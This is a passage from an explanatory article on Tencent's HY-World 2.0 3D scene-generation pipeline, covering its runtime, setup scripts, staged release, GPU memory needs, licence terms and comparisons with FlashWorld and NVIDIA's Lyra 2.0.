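Doubling the speed of the other parts would cut the total time to about eight and a half minutes, and adding more GPUs could never bring it below five. But planning also uses several neural networks, so it may have some room to get faster.

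FlashWorld takes nine seconds on a single H20. HY-World 2.0 takes 79 times as long, not counting any additional GPUs, but it covers many more viewpoints, and WorldStereo 2.0 produced more accurate geometry than FlashWorld in Tencent's single-photo test. FlashWorld may still be the better choice for someone who wants to try 50 ideas for a courtyard.

### One click or six steps

In its launch post, which traeai reposted, Tencent promises "One-click world generation". This refers to the hosted service, where Tencent runs the pipeline for the user. Tencent asked readers of the post to apply for access, while the Chinese version of the *HY-World 2.0* model card offers a free trial with the warning "Very Crowded Now", so a user may wait much longer than 12 minutes.

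Developers who run the open code have to complete six steps. They first make a panorama with a few lines of Python, then run five scripts listed on the *HY-World 2.0* model card:

| Script | What it does |
|---|---|
| `traj_generate.py` | plans the camera paths |
| `traj_render.py` | draws the point cloud as seen along each path |
| `video_gen.py` | generates the keyframes with WorldStereo 2.0 |
| `gen_gs_data.py` | prepares the pictures, aligned depth, normals and camera poses |
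| `world_gs_trainer.py` | trains and exports the Gaussians |

This is less convenient than one click, but it lets the developer catch mistakes early. Suppose the first two panoramas of the courtyard have a second well in the wrong place, and the third is fine. A developer who checks each panorama before continuing spends 3 × 15 + 697 = 742 seconds, whereas running the whole pipeline three times would take 2,136 seconds, or almost 36 minutes.

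The five scripts start from a panorama, so the developer could supply one from a 360° camera or another generator and avoid running the largest model in the system.

Scenario's hosted tools are a third option. One turns a picture into a panorama, and another turns the panorama into Gaussians. There is also a tool that reconstructs a real place from 2 to 64 photos or a video, with up to 15 million points, according to Rubloff. Tencent's own program keeps at most 32 video frames and 5 million Gaussians by default. Rubloff found no information on what a scene costs or which subscription includes these tools.

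### The order of release

At the launch on 16 April, developers could download only WorldMirror 2.0. A copy of the *HY-World 2.0* page from that time lists the panorama model, path planner and view generator as "Coming Soon", with HunyuanWorld 1.0 and the original WorldStereo as suggested substitutes. Tencent released the panorama model and its code on 11 May, followed by WorldStereo 2.0 and the rest of the generation code on 18 May.

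For 32 days, nobody outside Tencent could run the complete pipeline from prompt to scene on their own machines, although the technical report's abstract contains the sentence "We release all model weights, code, and technical details". Researchers who wanted to check the generation results in April had to use the hosted service or wait.

The statement is much closer to the truth now, but "all" is still too strong. Tencent has released inference code, which runs the finished models. The release plan on the model card leaves out WorldLens, the training code and the training data. In the Chinese version of the card, Tencent drops the word "all" and says only that it has released model weights, code and technical details.

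Some guides still describe what was available in April. The GPU rental company Clore.ai covers only WorldMirror in its guide, *Hunyuan World 2.0 (3D World Model)*, and says the other models haven't been released yet.

### Hardware and installation

Tencent now recommends CUDA 12.8, Nvidia's software for running calculations on GPUs, and Python 3.11 or later. In April it recommended CUDA 12.4, and its example used Python 3.10, so older instructions may not work with the full pipeline. Tencent advises developers to get WorldMirror 2.0 running first and then add what generation needs, including the Recast extension for path planning, which they have to install separately. Developers who want only reconstruction can use the official gsplat library instead of Tencent's modified version.

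The model card gives no memory requirements for generating a world. The weights alone set a rough minimum.

| Model | Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| HY-Pano-2 | 80 billion | 160 GB | 80 GB |
| WorldStereo 2.0 | 17 billion | 34 GB | 17 GB |
| WorldMirror 2.0 | 1.2 billion | 2.4 GB | 1.2 GB |

The models run one after another, so a GPU doesn't have to hold all of them at once, but the large panorama model at 16 bits still needs two H20s, which have 96 GB each. A developer who already has a panorama can skip that model, but WorldStereo 2.0 at 16 bits is still too big for the 24 GB of an RTX 4090. It might fit at 8 bits, though the pictures and intermediate results also need memory. Moving parts of a model between the GPU and ordinary memory would further reduce the GPU memory needed but slow generation.

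Reconstruction is far less demanding. Clore.ai's guide estimates that WorldMirror 2.0 needs 12 to 24 GB of GPU memory, which roughly agrees with the 15 GB that Tencent measured for 32 medium-sized pictures. WorldMirror 2.0 can't generate what a photo leaves out, so the guide is misleading when it recommends an RTX 4090 for turning a "single image" into a scene. The guide's minimum of 80 GB of disk space is also enough only for reconstruction, because the three models in the table take up about 196 GB at 16 bits.

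### Whether "open source" fits

Tencent calls HY-World 2.0 open source but releases it under a custom licence, `tencent-hy-world-2.0-community`. Clore.ai points out that this isn't a standard open-source licence such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, and that its commercial terms differ from those of Tencent's object generator, Hunyuan3D 2.1.

Tencent's licences for other models restrict where people can use them and require businesses above a certain size to get separate permission. The Hunyuan 3D 2.0 licence (Tencent, 2025) excludes the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea, and sets the threshold at 1 million monthly users. The HunyuanImage 3.0 licence (Tencent, 2025) excludes the same places but sets the threshold at 100 million. Because the thresholds differ so much, a developer can't infer the terms for HY-World 2.0 from an older licence.

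Scenario's version of the reconstruction model also has a regional restriction. Rubloff reports a tag that lists the EU, the US and South Korea. This differs from the two older licences, which exclude the UK but not the US. The tag may reflect an agreement between Scenario and Tencent, or a decision by Scenario, so it doesn't show what people can do with the downloadable files.

A company in any of these places that wants to build a game on HY-World 2.0 should first check `License.txt` in the repository for the permitted territory, the user threshold and any limits on what the system may be used for. It should also check the terms for Qwen3-VL, SAM3 and MoGe-2, which the pipeline uses but which come from other companies.

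The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely used definition of open source, requires that a licence not discriminate against people, groups or fields of work. A licence that excluded countries or large companies would fail this test. ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of software licences, classes the two older Tencent licences as "Source-available", meaning people can get the files but face restrictions on their use. "Open-weight" is the safer description for HY-World 2.0 because it is correct whatever the licence permits.

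### Other systems that produce 3D scenes

NVIDIA's Lyra 2.0 also generates scenes by producing views with a video model and then turning them into 3D. The main difference is that HY-World 2.0 sends the camera out from the centre of one panorama on many medium-length paths, while Lyra 2.0 generates long walkthrough videos. In the example street, a walkthrough could turn the corner into the side street that WorldNav can't plan for.

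NVIDIA identifies two problems with long walks, "spatial forgetting" and "temporal drifting". Spatial forgetting happens when the camera returns to a place and the model no longer has access to the frames that showed it. To prevent this, Lyra 2.0 keeps each frame's geometry and uses it to direct information from earlier frames to the new view. WorldStereo 2.0's retrieved pictures serve much the same purpose. Temporal drifting is the build-up of errors during the walk. NVIDIA trains the model to correct these errors, much as the HY-World team trains WorldStereo 2.0 on damaged inputs.

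Tencent's single-photo reconstruction test included the first Lyra, not Lyra 2.0, so a developer can't use WorldStereo 2.0's lead in that test to choose between the current systems. Courtyards and streets would also need separate tests, because a panorama already shows most of a small courtyard, while a walkthrough model has more of an advantage on a long street.

Scenario also offers VAST AI's TripoSplat as a third engine for making Gaussian scenes, alongside Marble and HY-World 2.0. Tencent's researchers have kept working on parts of the pipeline, with Zuo and colleagues' cube layout and Yin and colleagues' jointly generated panoramas. Neither project has been through the same comparison with Marble, so their better component scores don't yet show how much better a finished courtyard would look.
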